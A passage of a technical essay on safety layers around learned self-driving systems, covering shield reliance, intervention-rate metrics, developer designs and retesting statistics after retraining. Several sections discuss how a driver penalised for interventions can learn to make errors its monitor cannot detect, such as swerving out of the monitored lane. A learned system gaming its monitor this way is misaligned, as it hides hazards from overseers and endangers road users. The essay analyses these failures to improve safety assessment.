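Adding the shield after training lowered the score of the network in the first row by about a tenth. A network trained without the shield can keep steering toward a limit while the shield keeps correcting it, which makes the flight jerky. Training with the shield reduced this problem, but with a small penalty the network could hardly fly the course without the shield. With a penalty weight of 10, the average score was the same with and without the shield, although the scores without it varied widely. Removing the shield still led to some violations of the safety limits.

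The best score with the shield was 214, only slightly above the 210 of the best network trained without it, and scores typically varied by about 14. The shield made a much larger difference during training, when networks broke a limit in about 0.2% of steps with it and 67% to 83% without it. That reduction would matter most to a developer training a real vehicle.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 networks, using ten random seeds for each setting. In one task, a spacecraft had to dock slowly while a safety layer enforced speed limits. When the spacecraft moved in two dimensions and the layer corrected it silently, networks trained with PPO, a common algorithm, docked in 92% of tests with the layer and 34% without it. A small penalty for interventions changed these figures to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, the penalised networks did about equally well with the layer (89%) and without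 it (92%).

Among networks trained with the same settings, some came to rely on the layer and others did not, depending on the random seed. Retraining a driver with the same data and method could therefore produce one that relies on the safety layer even if the previous one did not. Training without the layer but with a penalty for breaking the limits was consistently among the best methods when the researchers tested the networks on their own.

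The driver's reliance on the shield may be harmless if the shield is perfect and always on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a shield can reach the best safe performance if the shield prevents every violation and restricts the driver no more than necessary. A safety layer with coverage below 1 misses some violations, so the proof does not apply to it.

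In the earlier frontal and crossing example, version 1 created 80 frontal hazards per million kilometres. Suppose silent correction produces a driver that leaves most braking to the layer and creates 980 frontal hazards over the same distance, of which the layer still resolves 95%. Coverage rises from 78% to 93%, but crashes also rise, from 22 to 67 per million kilometres.

A driver can also come to rely on one version of the shield. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to avoid unnecessary overrides, calls it critical to use the same shield in training and deployment. A new driver can work with an unchanged shield if it trains with that shield. In *FAITH* (2026), the researchers froze a learned shield and trained a new driver through it, and the pair performed about as well as the original system in both test environments. Without training through the shield, task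 performance fell and safety dropped slightly. Safety also fell when they cut the maximum penalty to a quarter of its original value, but doubling it brought no gain.

### Retraining after each takeover

Neural Simplex turns takeovers into training data while the vehicle is in use. Phan and colleagues demonstrated it on a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors, which had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. The fallback takes over if the network's next command would leave too little room to stop 20 centimetres from an obstacle. It stops the rover, turns it towards a clear direction and drives until there is enough space to hand back control.

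Meanwhile the network keeps proposing commands that the rover does not carry out. At each step, a program simulates what the network's command would have done and stores the result as a training example, so the network can still learn from unsafe commands. A command that would have triggered a takeover scores −20,000, one that would have reached the target scores 10,000, and any other loses points according to the remaining distance.

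Phan and colleagues started the rover from 10,000 random positions. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs and drove for about 71,000 steps in total, or about 16 seconds per affected run. Each step produced one update to the network. The researchers then tested the network without the safety layer from the same 1,000 positions at four stages, ending each run at the first command that would have triggered a takeover.

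| Result of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover needed | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

After 50,000 updates, the network needed fewer than half as many takeovers as before but ran out of time more often. By the end of training, both takeovers and timeouts were below their original levels.

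Continuing the original training helped much less. After 71,000 more updates, 108 runs needed a takeover and 224 ran out of time. Even 3 million more updates reduced takeovers only to 78. Phan and colleagues attribute Neural Simplex's advantage to its focus on situations close to the takeover boundary, which come up less often in ordinary training from random positions.

The rover's training and tests used the same stationary obstacles. A car would need a simulator that also predicts how pedestrians and other drivers would respond to the rejected command. Neural Simplex also changes the network during operation, so each new version drives without being tested first. The rover stays safe with these untested versions only because its fallback and takeover rule do not depend on the network.

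### Fewer interventions, but perhaps lower coverage

A driver that needs fewer interventions may be safer, with the safety layer left as a reserve for rare mistakes. But training on interventions may remove only the errors that the monitor can detect, in which case the monitor would catch a smaller share of the driver's remaining errors.

Both can be partly right. With version 1, the layer resolves 78 of every 100 hazards. Suppose that training on interventions removes 70 of those 78 and none of the other 22. The driver alone is then much safer, because it creates 30 hazards instead of 100. But the layer resolves only 8 of those 30, so coverage has fallen to 27%, and the complete car still has 22 crashes.

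The result depends largely on whether the detected and missed errors share a cause. If many of both come from driving too fast, the driver may slow down to avoid interventions and so also make fewer of the errors the monitor misses. If that halves the missed hazards to 11, crashes halve too, although coverage is still only 42%. But the driver might instead avoid braking interventions by swerving out of the lane the monitor checks. If this added 5 crossing hazards, it would cause 4 or 5 more crashes.

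The pessimistic outcome seems more likely if developers train the driver mainly on interventions from public roads. Crashes there are too rare to teach the driver much, while interventions are more frequent. A simulator, by contrast, can penalise every crash, including those the monitor did not foresee.

The rover experiment supports the optimistic view, and so does another by Phan and colleagues, in which a network controlled a simulated insulin pump. Before retraining, the network gave doses in all 1,000 test runs from which the fallback could not guarantee recovery. After 61 updates, it gave no such doses. But in both experiments, the researchers counted errors with the same rule that triggered the takeovers. For the rover, they also assumed that no obstacle extended more than 1 centimetre into the gaps between its sensors. If a thin pole had stood in such a gap, the rover could have driven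 towards it without this being recorded as an error.

The evidence for the pessimistic view is indirect. Coverage fell in the CARLA experiment without any training on the monitor's alerts, and none of the shielded-training experiments described here tested whether training on the alerts would lower coverage further.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) shows that a network may learn to avoid collisions in familiar situations but not in others. In a test with three agents and four obstacles, one algorithm's network collided in 98.3% of episodes after the researchers removed the shield. They then added a training goal that made the network imitate a shielded controller, and the collisions stopped. But in a scene with 16 agents, the same kind of network collided in 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the version. The training data contained no near-collisions in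 crowds.

### Why the intervention rate is a poor measure of safety

Stolz and colleagues define the intervention rate as the probability that the driver proposes an action that the shield does not permit, averaged over the situations that the shielded vehicle encounters. A high rate means that the driver and the shield often disagree, but either could be wrong.

Counting each intervention as one event, and leaving out those that fail to prevent a crash,

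interventions per kilometre = *h* × *c* + *f*,

where *h* again stands for hazards, *c* for coverage and *f* for false interventions. The invented figures below are per million kilometres and ignore any crashes that false interventions cause.

| Change | Hazards | Coverage | False interventions | All interventions | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 100 | 180 | 20 |
| The driver creates fewer hazards | 50 | 80% | 100 | 140 | 10 |
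| The monitor raises fewer false alarms | 100 | 80% | 60 | 140 | 20 |
| The monitor misses more of the hazards | 100 | 40% | 100 | 140 | 60 |

Interventions fall from 180 to 140 in all three cases, but crashes halve in the first, stay the same in the second and triple in the third. The intervention rate is even harder to interpret when training penalises interventions, because the driver can then improve its score by making errors that the monitor misses.

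Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues show that the rate is also a poor guide to how well the driver does its task. The next table compares scores with no penalty and with their strongest penalty, for the single-command algorithm with the shield in the environment. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Task | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, strongest penalty | Score, no penalty | Score, strongest penalty |
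|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −12 | −45 |
| Drone | 194 | 46 | −49 | −43 |
| Robot among obstacles | 84 | 97 | −34 | −48 |
| Battery and heat pump | 17 | 0 | −16 | −21 |

When interventions were penalised, only the drone had both fewer of them and a better score. In the building, the penalty eliminated interventions but made the control worse. For the robot, whose best route ran close to the obstacles, the penalty led to more interventions. The researchers designed the shield to keep the system within its limits in every case, so frequent interventions did not mean that the system was unsafe.

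Stolz and colleagues found something similar after they corrected the shield for changes to their simulated vehicle. When the vehicle had a lower mass or stronger acceleration, the shield intervened more often, but the vehicle reached its goal about as often as before or more often.

Counting time steps instead of events distorts the rate further. A shield that runs ten times a second makes 100 interventions if it gently limits the car's speed for 10 seconds. It makes only 25 during an emergency stop from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared, which takes 2.5 seconds, although the stop is far more likely to mean that the driver made a dangerous mistake.

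## What developers have built around learned drivers

Companies with cars on public roads publish far less about their safety layers than researchers do about drones and model cars, and mostly describe designs rather than measurements. Four give enough detail to compare. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, run driverless taxis. Mobileye earns its revenue from driver assistance and plans a robotaxi service, according to Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*. NVIDIA, the chip maker, sells computers and driving software to car makers.

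The Mercedes-Benz CLA combines NVIDIA's end-to-end driving software with a "classical safety stack", according to a daily.dev summary of an NVIDIA post. Mercedes sells the system as driver assistance, so a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary, which makes that person part of the safety layer. If an update makes the software better, the person may watch less closely, and the automatic part of the layer then has to catch more of the remaining errors alone.

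Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. This description does not cover what checks those networks. Waymo told Axios that it had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation.

### What happens to a bad plan

Waymo's validation layer checks every path that the learned driver proposes. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision. The company's two posts about the layer do not explain what the car does after a rejection. It could request another path, follow a stored one or brake.

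In its safety case framework, which sets out its argument that its cars are safe enough, Zoox (2026) describes an extra collision check that intervenes if it finds the planned path unsafe. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Machine Learning Engineer*, this Collision Avoidance System looks for imminent collisions along the car's intended path. In Popov and Strigini's terms, it is a partial checker. These descriptions give no reason to expect it to react if the car illegally passes a school bus on a clear road, whereas Waymo's layer also checks compliance with traffic laws.

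NVIDIA and Mobileye let the car switch to a different plan. A diagram in NVIDIA's brief on Halos, its safety system, shows an end-to-end model beside a modular stack with its own perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails then send either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan to the controls.

Mobileye calls its version Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary is a complete driving system that plans a path, and the guardian is a monitor that checks the path. If the guardian rejects it, the car follows the path of the fallback, a second complete driving system. Because a false alarm does not have to stop the car, it should be less harmful than one that triggers an emergency brake. However, Mobileye has to build and maintain two driving systems.

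A simpler design would brake whenever any one of three sensors detected a reason to. Mobileye calculates that this would triple unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation*. A majority vote avoids that problem but works only for yes-or-no decisions, because there is no majority if three systems select left, right and straight on.

### How separate the layer is

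Zoox says that its collision check uses perception and algorithms separate from the main system's. The check can therefore detect a pedestrian whom the main system has missed, and retraining the main system does not change what the check detects. According to the job advertisement, the check processes raw data from the vehicle's sensor suite, so the two systems probably share at least some sensors. If so, the kind of smoke that led Zoox to recall the software in all 105 of its robotaxis (NHTSA, 2026) could degrade both systems at once. The advertisement also mentions deep learning alongside geometric algorithms, so parts of the check may need retraining too.

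The separation between Waymo's learned driver and its validation layer is harder to judge. The driver is derived from the Waymo Foundation Model, which is too big to run in a car. Engineers adapt that model into a "teacher" for driving, then train a smaller "student" to imitate the teacher. According to Waymo, the part of the foundation model that generates paths also generates "signals for trajectory validation", and the onboard network mirrors this structure. If the validation layer relies heavily on those signals, retraining could change both the proposed path and the signals used to check it at once. The layer may well have other inputs, and retraining would not change its fixed physical limits.

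Waymo's driver, its simulator and the Critic, the software that scores the driving, all come from the same foundation model. Waymo writes that without a good Critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". The shared origin brings back some of that risk. If the foundation model represents a situation badly, the driver could handle it badly, the simulator could reproduce it badly and the Critic could score the driving too generously. Waymo presents the shared origin as an advantage, because an improvement to the foundation model benefits all three.

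Mobileye goes furthest in separating sensors. Its *True Redundancy* describes two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each of which builds a full model of the surroundings by itself. Many developers instead merge their sensors into one model, with each sensor filling in what the others cannot measure.

Its chief executive and chief technology officer also have a mathematical argument against training one network on all the sensors. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* assumes that radar and lidar are easy to learn from, that the camera is hard to learn from, and that each is wrong in a small share ε of cases. Once the network has learned to use an easy sensor, it is right nearly all the time, and only the remaining errors push it to learn from the camera. Learning to use the camera then takes about 1/ε times as long as it would with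 the camera alone, or a thousand times as long if ε is 1/1,000. The proof concerns an artificial problem with a handful of two-valued variables, so it shows that the difficulty can occur, but not how serious it is in a real car. Separate channels also have a practical advantage for updates, because engineers can retrain the camera networks without changing the other channel's weights.

A safety layer that runs on the same computer as the learned driver fails if that computer fails. NVIDIA's *Self-Driving Safety Report* claims diverse and redundant computers, sensors and software. Zoox builds redundant hardware into its vehicles, but its framework does not specify a separate computer for the collision check, and neither of Waymo's posts specifies one for the validation layer.

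### Multiplying the failure rates

Mobileye supports its design with a calculation. Suppose that the primary, the guardian and the fallback each fail with probability ε, independently of each other. The car then follows a bad path in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian approves its path.
- The primary is wrong and the guardian rejects its path, but the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian wrongly rejects its path and the fallback is wrong.

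The probabilities add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, the error rate of a majority vote among three. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz use one failure in 1,000 hours as their example of ε. Treating each hour as one trial, the combined system would fail about once in 330,000 hours.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) applies the same reasoning to two sensing systems. Its target is one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. Two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours, which beats the target by a factor of ten. But if there is a 10% chance that the systems are not independent, Littlewood and Povyakalo's bound gives one joint failure in about 100,000 hours, which misses the target by a factor of 100.

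An earlier Mobileye paper allows for some dependence. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider three subsystems that each miss a danger with probability at most *p*, and derive

P(the majority misses the danger) ≤ 3*cp*².

Here *c* is the factor by which two subsystems miss dangers together more often than they would if independent. They wanted such a bound because checking the whole system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

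Measuring *p* takes far less driving, but measuring *c* can still take a great deal. If each subsystem fails once in 1,000 hours, two independent ones would fail together once in a million hours. To show with 95% confidence that *c* is no more than 3, a developer would need about a million hours of driving with both subsystems running and no double failure. In practice, much of the reduction in test driving depends on an engineering argument that *c* is small.

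Retraining can change *c* as well as *p*. In the earlier smoke example, 350 pedestrians were missed by both the driver and the safety layer. If their misses had been independent, that number would have been about 106, so *c* was 3.3. When retraining halved the driver's misses in clear air, *c* rose to 5.4. A developer who multiplied the new miss rate by the old *c* would have expected both to miss about 183 pedestrians, but they missed 300.

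### A safety layer with published results

Mobileye's figures are assumptions and bounds. Measurements of a safety layer on a full-sized car are rare, and the most detailed come from a prototype several years old, which Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) describe in *SafetyNet*. Working at Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, they trained a network to plan the car's path by imitating 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco.

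One rule-based safety layer rejects a path proposed by the network if the car can't physically follow it, if it breaks one of a few traffic rules, or if it comes too close to the positions a separate module predicts for other road users. The layer then generates alternatives that follow the lane while keeping speed, keeping distance or making an emergency stop. It applies the same checks to these alternatives and chooses the passing one closest to the network's path.

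The researchers simulated drives based on another 80 hours of recordings, with the layer off and with it on. The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Network alone | With the safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer reduced collisions by 95%. This figure is close to coverage as defined here, although any collisions the layer caused would lower it. At an average of 20 mph, 80 hours would come to about 1,600 miles, with about 146 collisions with the layer off and 7 with it on. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could then be anywhere from about 90% to 98%.

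The simulation also left out crashes caused by perception failures. It included only the road users that the car's perception system had recorded, so the simulated car could not hit a pedestrian whom the system had missed. On the road, the safety layer would have depended on that same system.

Vitelli and colleagues also ran the unchanged layer with planners trained on 5, 50, 150 and 300 hours of driving, which is close to a retraining experiment. With the layer on, collisions stayed near zero for all four planners, and the researchers concluded that a developer could safely deploy even an immature one. This finding seems at first to contradict the CARLA result.

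Coverage may still have fallen. If the least trained planner alone had crashed ten times as often as the most trained one, and both had 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles with the layer on, coverage would have gone from 99.5% to 95% during training without the car becoming less safe. "Near zero" also understates that collision rate, which is one every 217 miles. Differences between versions that look small on the graph would matter a great deal in a taxi fleet. Unlike the CARLA brake, though, the layer could replace a bad path at any point in the drive.

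The layer caught the network cutting corners and treating buses as if they were the size of cars. It missed a case where the car was driving close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, because it had no rule limiting how close the car could get to the line. If more training data taught the network about buses but not about the centre line, the 95% would drop.

In more than 150 miles of road tests in San Francisco with human safety drivers, the safety layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. At the collision rate from simulation, the car would have averaged 0.7 collisions over that distance, so even a drive without collisions would be weak evidence of safety.

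### What developers say about updates

Waymo retrains its driver continuously but does not say how often it releases a new version. In 2025 it published the criteria it uses to decide whether a driver is ready, which it says already support its operations (Waymo, 2025).

One part of Waymo's testing comes close to measuring how well the car copes with hazards. In *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues put the complete system through conflicts that require urgent evasive action. Testing the complete system is the right way to catch a bad match between the learned driver and the safety layer, but passing a test does not show which of them avoided the crash. Other road users start these conflicts, so the method does not cover hazards that the retrained driver creates, such as pulling out in front of someone.

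Zoox is more explicit about what triggers new tests. Before any safety-relevant software release or change to its hardware or operations, it updates the safety case and estimates how many miles the service will drive per collision, per injury and per death. The estimate adds up the risks from driving software, vehicle hardware and operations, including mistakes by remote staff. To assess the software, Zoox searches simulated scenarios for the conditions most likely to cause a collision and replays recorded drives through the latest version. It also stages difficult scenes on closed courses. Finally, human drivers supervise the new software on public roads before it drives alone.

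This procedure covers the driver and the collision check together, so it could in principle detect an update like the one from C2 to C5. Zoox might not reject such an update, however, because it compares the estimate with a target derived from human driving, not with its previous release. If the target were one collision in a million miles, an update that raised the car's collision rate from one in 3 million miles to one in 2 million would pass. Zoox also tracks other measures, such as near misses, which might reveal the decline.

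Zoox's estimate may also be out of date once the driver is retrained. Zoox weights its simulation results by how often its fleet has met each situation, but the fleet was running earlier software at the time, and a retrained driver may meet a different mix of situations.

Mobileye tests perception and driving decisions separately. It checks perception offline, using data from billions of miles driven by customers with its driver-assistance systems. It defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. Under that definition, perception errors depend partly on driving decisions, because the car's speed helps determine whether a late detection leads to a crash. Retraining the part that chooses the speed can therefore change the number of perception errors, even if the perception networks stay the same.

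### Claims and outside checks

The table compares the five designs. The last row lists what outsiders have examined, and the other rows rely on the developers' own accounts.

| | Waymo | Zoox | Mobileye | NVIDIA | Level 5 prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Driverless taxis | Driverless taxis | Driver assistance; robotaxis planned | Driver assistance in the Mercedes CLA; robotaxi platform | Tests with safety drivers |
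| Separation from the learned driver | Separate layer, but the driving model may supply some of its evidence | Own perception and algorithms, probably some shared sensors | Separate camera and radar-lidar channels | Modular stack beside the end-to-end model | Own rules, shared perception |
| Rules or learning | Both | Both | Both | Conventional stack and guardrails | Rules |
| Response to a bad plan | Rejects it | Intervenes | Switches to a second driving system | Switches to a fallback plan | Substitutes the closest safe path |
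| Interval between updates | "Continuous", no figure | No figure | None known | None known | Not applicable |
| Figures for the layer | None | None | Theoretical bounds | None known | 95% fewer simulated collisions; in control 7.9% of the time on the road |
| Tests after an update | Simulation, then the safety framework | New safety case for each safety-relevant release | Perception and driving decisions tested separately | None known for the pair | Same layer tried with four planners |
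| Outside scrutiny | Investigations of incidents | Recalls and collision reports | None known for the layer | Certified development process; award for the whole CLA | None known |

None of the outside checks measures coverage. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* cites a certification from TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, that applies to the development process. NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory for its partners' systems, which the US accreditation board ANAB has accredited. The accreditation is some assurance of competence, but the inspectors work for the company that supplies the technology. Euro NCAP named the CLA its best performer of 2025, but that award covers the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash.

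Publishing a safety case is not certification. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that Zoox's framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions, but gives regulators and researchers something concrete to examine. They cannot examine the result, however. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers but does not define "significantly" or publish its current estimate.

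Zoox told Axios that 3 million miles of driving give it quite high confidence in its predictions. That is plausible for common collisions. But 3 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that deaths happen less than once in a million miles. Human drivers do much better than that, so the estimate for deaths has to come almost entirely from analysis.

### Why crash records do not reveal coverage

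Waymo has by far the largest driverless record of the four. Waymo (2026) reports that over 220 million miles, through March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The company made the comparison itself and included crashes regardless of fault.

These figures describe the learned driver and the safety layer together. If a driver creates 220 hazards and its layer resolves 90% of them, the car has 22 crashes. A car whose driver creates 25 hazards and whose layer resolves 12% of them also has 22. Their crash records would look identical, but the first car depends almost completely on its layer and the second hardly at all. If the share of hazards the layer resolves fell from 90% to 80% after retraining, the first car's crashes would double, assuming the number of hazards stayed the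 same. The same ten-point drop in the second car, from 12% to 2%, would add only two or three crashes.

A record of that length also covers many software versions, and a fault in one of them may not show up in it. For example, Waymo linked no collisions to the release that drove past stopped school buses.

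## What must be tested again after retraining

Coverage measured with one driver may not hold for the next, so Terrosi and colleagues want developers to assess the driver and the safety layer together at every change. The most direct way is to drive the complete car and count its crashes. If it crashes λ times per kilometre on average, its probability of covering *n* kilometres without a crash is e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when λ*n* reaches about 3. After *n* kilometres without a crash, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below about

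3 / *n*.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. An automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. The table also shows the formula's results for their figures on less serious events.

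| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without the event | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

If the developer releases a retrained driver every month, the 100 cars cover 1.8 million miles between releases. If nobody dies, the developer can conclude only that the death rate is below 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. Reaching 275 million miles in a month would take about 15,000 cars, and the count would start again with the next release. Car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components, but even that standard would require 64 million miles.

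These distances apply only if the test has no crashes. One crash raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and three crashes raise it to 7.8. According to Kalra and Paddock, estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data on about 96 deaths.

Comparing two versions also requires a lot of driving. In the CARLA experiment, the complete car crashed 13% more often on average with C5 than with C2. Distinguishing a difference that small from chance would take about 500 crashes per version, or about 270 million miles each at the human rate for reported crashes.

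Joint testing is cheaper in simulation, but it takes longer as the driver improves. To collect 300 hazards, a developer would have to simulate 3 million km with a driver that creates 100 hazards per million kilometres, and 6 million km with one that creates 50. Starting each run in a dangerous situation would save time, but the new driver might not get into those situations.

### Starting from the old version's record

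An assessor can use Bayesian inference to count earlier evidence. The assessor starts with a prior belief about the crash rate and updates it as the car drives. A complete prior gives a probability to every possible crash rate, which is more than anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore requires only one or two beliefs from the assessor, then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) uses this method to combine road tests of autonomous vehicles with evidence from design and verification.

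A simple version shows how it works. Let *p* be the highest acceptable death rate and ε a stricter target that the engineers designed for. Before the test, the assessor has confidence θ that the car meets the stricter target. The most pessimistic prior then puts all of θ exactly at ε and all of the doubt just above *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is acceptable is at least

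θe<sup>−ε*n*</sup> / (θe<sup>−ε*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)e<sup>−*pn*</sup>).

If *p* is the human death rate and ε a tenth of it, reaching 95% confidence takes these distances:

| Confidence before the test that the car meets the stricter target | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

With a prior confidence of 90%, the method reduces the required distance to little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but with 50% it does not reduce it at all.

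After retraining, part of the prior confidence can come from the old version. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues extended the method to argue from safe operation before a change to safety after it, if the assessor can justify assuming an improvement. In the example, suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old car met the stricter target and 95% confident that retraining did not make the car worse. The two doubts add up to at most 10%, so the new car starts with at least 90% confidence. If the developer keeps retraining without collecting more evidence, each update adds another 5% of doubt. After ten updates, confidence could be as low as 45%.

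Showing that retraining did not make things worse requires testing the complete car, because the change from C2 to C5 in CARLA would have wrongly passed a test of the learned driver alone.

A small increase in an assessor's doubt can greatly increase the testing needed. Littlewood and Povyakalo give the example of an assessor who wants to claim that two systems, one failing once in 10,000 demands and the other once in 1,000, fail together at most once in a million. An assessor with 1% doubt that the pair does at least as well as two independent systems needs 1,055 demands without a joint failure, while one with 10% doubt needs 43,667. If retraining the driver raised an assessor's doubt from 1% to 10%, the developer would need about 41 times as many tests.

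*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a related method, developed by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, for releasing a car in stages. The developer initially reduces the risk by limiting how much the cars drive. Safe driving then supports a prediction about the next limited stretch of operation.

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that an update has added no new cause of serious crashes. If it has added one, let *x* be the probability that the cars drive the first *n* kilometres without such a crash. If they do, the probability that they drive another *n* kilometres without one is

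(0.9 + 0.1*x*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*).

This is at least 97%, whatever the value of *x*. For the next 10*n* kilometres, the minimum is 93%. The developer can therefore justify a short extension with more confidence than a release to the whole fleet, but still needs other tests to support the starting figure of 90%.

### Reweighting old coverage figures

A developer may be able to reuse coverage figures if they are broken down by type of hazard. In the earlier frontal and crossing example, the developer could have calculated version 2's coverage from its 20 frontal and 30 crossing hazards and the old coverage of each kind, without testing the safety layer again:

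(20 × 95% + 30 × 10%) / 50 = 44%.

In general,

new coverage = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub>*c*<sub>k</sub>,

where *c*<sub>k</sub> is the old coverage for hazard class *k* and *w*<sub>k</sub> is that class's share of the new driver's hazards. The weights must be shares of hazards, since shares of distance can give the wrong answer even for an unchanged driver.

This calculation assumes that the safety layer resolves the same share of hazards in each class after retraining as before. Suppose that 76 of version 1's 80 frontal hazards happen at low speed, where the layer resolves them all, and 4 happen at high speed, where it resolves none. Its frontal coverage is 95%. If retraining removes 60 of the low-speed hazards, 16 low-speed and 4 high-speed hazards remain, and frontal coverage falls to 80%. The car then has 31 crashes per million kilometres instead of the predicted 28.

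Reweighting would have failed badly in one case from the CARLA results. With C2, coverage was between 73% and 76% at all four traffic levels, so any weighted average of those figures would have predicted coverage in the same range for C5, where it was actually between 54% and 60%. Traffic level was therefore the wrong way to divide the hazards. Without a breakdown of the crashes by type, nobody can tell whether other classes, such as frontal and crossing, would have worked.

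Narrower classes make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer hazards in each. Suppose a developer splits 300 hazards into 30 classes of 10. Even if the layer resolves all 10 hazards in a class, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that it misses less than 26% of the hazards in that class. A retrained driver may also create a type of hazard that the old one never did. Until the developer has tested the layer on that type, the cautious choice is to assume the layer resolves none of those hazards.

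Reweighting also requires records that distinguish one kind of failure from another. Salako and Muhammad found that logs without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. In one of their examples, a monitor makes two unnecessary interventions and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. A less detailed log might record only that four decisions were wrong.

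They also recommend dividing the records by operating conditions, for example dry city streets by day at 10–15 metres per second with software version 5.2. Retraining the driver changes the software version and so starts a new set of records. Even if the monitor's code is unchanged, its inputs change, because they include the planned path and the new driver plans different paths.

### Replaying recorded drives

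Developers can run the retrained driver on sensor data from their large archives of recorded drives. This shows what the new network detects and which path it proposes at each moment, so developers can quickly find, for example, a pedestrian whom the old network detected and the new one misses.

A recorded drive stops being a valid test once the new driver would have acted differently. Suppose the recorded car passed a parked van at 10 metres per second and the new driver would have passed it at 12. After three seconds, the car would be 6 metres ahead of where the cameras recorded the scene. A child behind the van might be visible from one position and hidden from the other. A cyclist who waited for the recorded car might have crossed in front of one driven differently.

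A simulator can generate new views and make other road users respond, but the result depends on how realistic those views and responses are. The exact replays in the CARLA experiment avoided this problem, but each could test the safety layer only with the version of the driver that had made the recording.

Road recordings can also help developers judge the monitor's decisions. If the monitor approves a plan and nothing else intervenes, the rest of the recording shows whether the approval was correct. Decisions to brake are harder to judge because the recording can't show what would have happened otherwise. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary.

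To judge whether an intervention was necessary, the developer must reconstruct the drive without it. Schwall and colleagues did this with data from automated cars on public roads, and modelled how other road users might have responded. Such a reconstruction is an estimate. If the developer wrongly assumes that a pedestrian would have stepped back, they may classify a necessary intervention as a false one. After retraining, the developer must also predict what the new driver would have done, and errors in that prediction add to errors about the pedestrian.

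### Counting what the update breaks

Negative flips, which software engineers call regressions, are more complicated to count for a driver with a safety layer because each test scenario has three possible outcomes: the driver needs no intervention, the layer prevents a crash, or the car crashes. Comparing outcomes before and after retraining gives nine combinations. The invented figures below are for 1,000 scenarios.

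| Old version | New driver copes | New layer outcome: crash prevented | New version crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver coped | 888 | 2 | 10 | 900 |
| Layer prevented a crash | 58 | 19 | 1 | 78 |
| Car crashed | 4 | 1 | 17 | 22 |
| Total | 950 | 22 | 28 | 1,000 |

With the retrained driver, the complete car has 11 new crashes and avoids only 5 of the old ones. A test of the driver alone would show a large improvement, because the new driver handles 62 scenarios that the old one failed and fails only 12 that the old one handled. In one of the new crashes, both drivers failed when tested alone, and the safety layer prevented a crash only with the old one. A regression test of the driver alone would miss this case because the driver's result did not change.

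The difference could still be due to chance. If new and avoided crashes were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur about one time in five. But engineers can examine each of the 11 new crashes without waiting for a statistically significant difference, and may find that several have the same cause.

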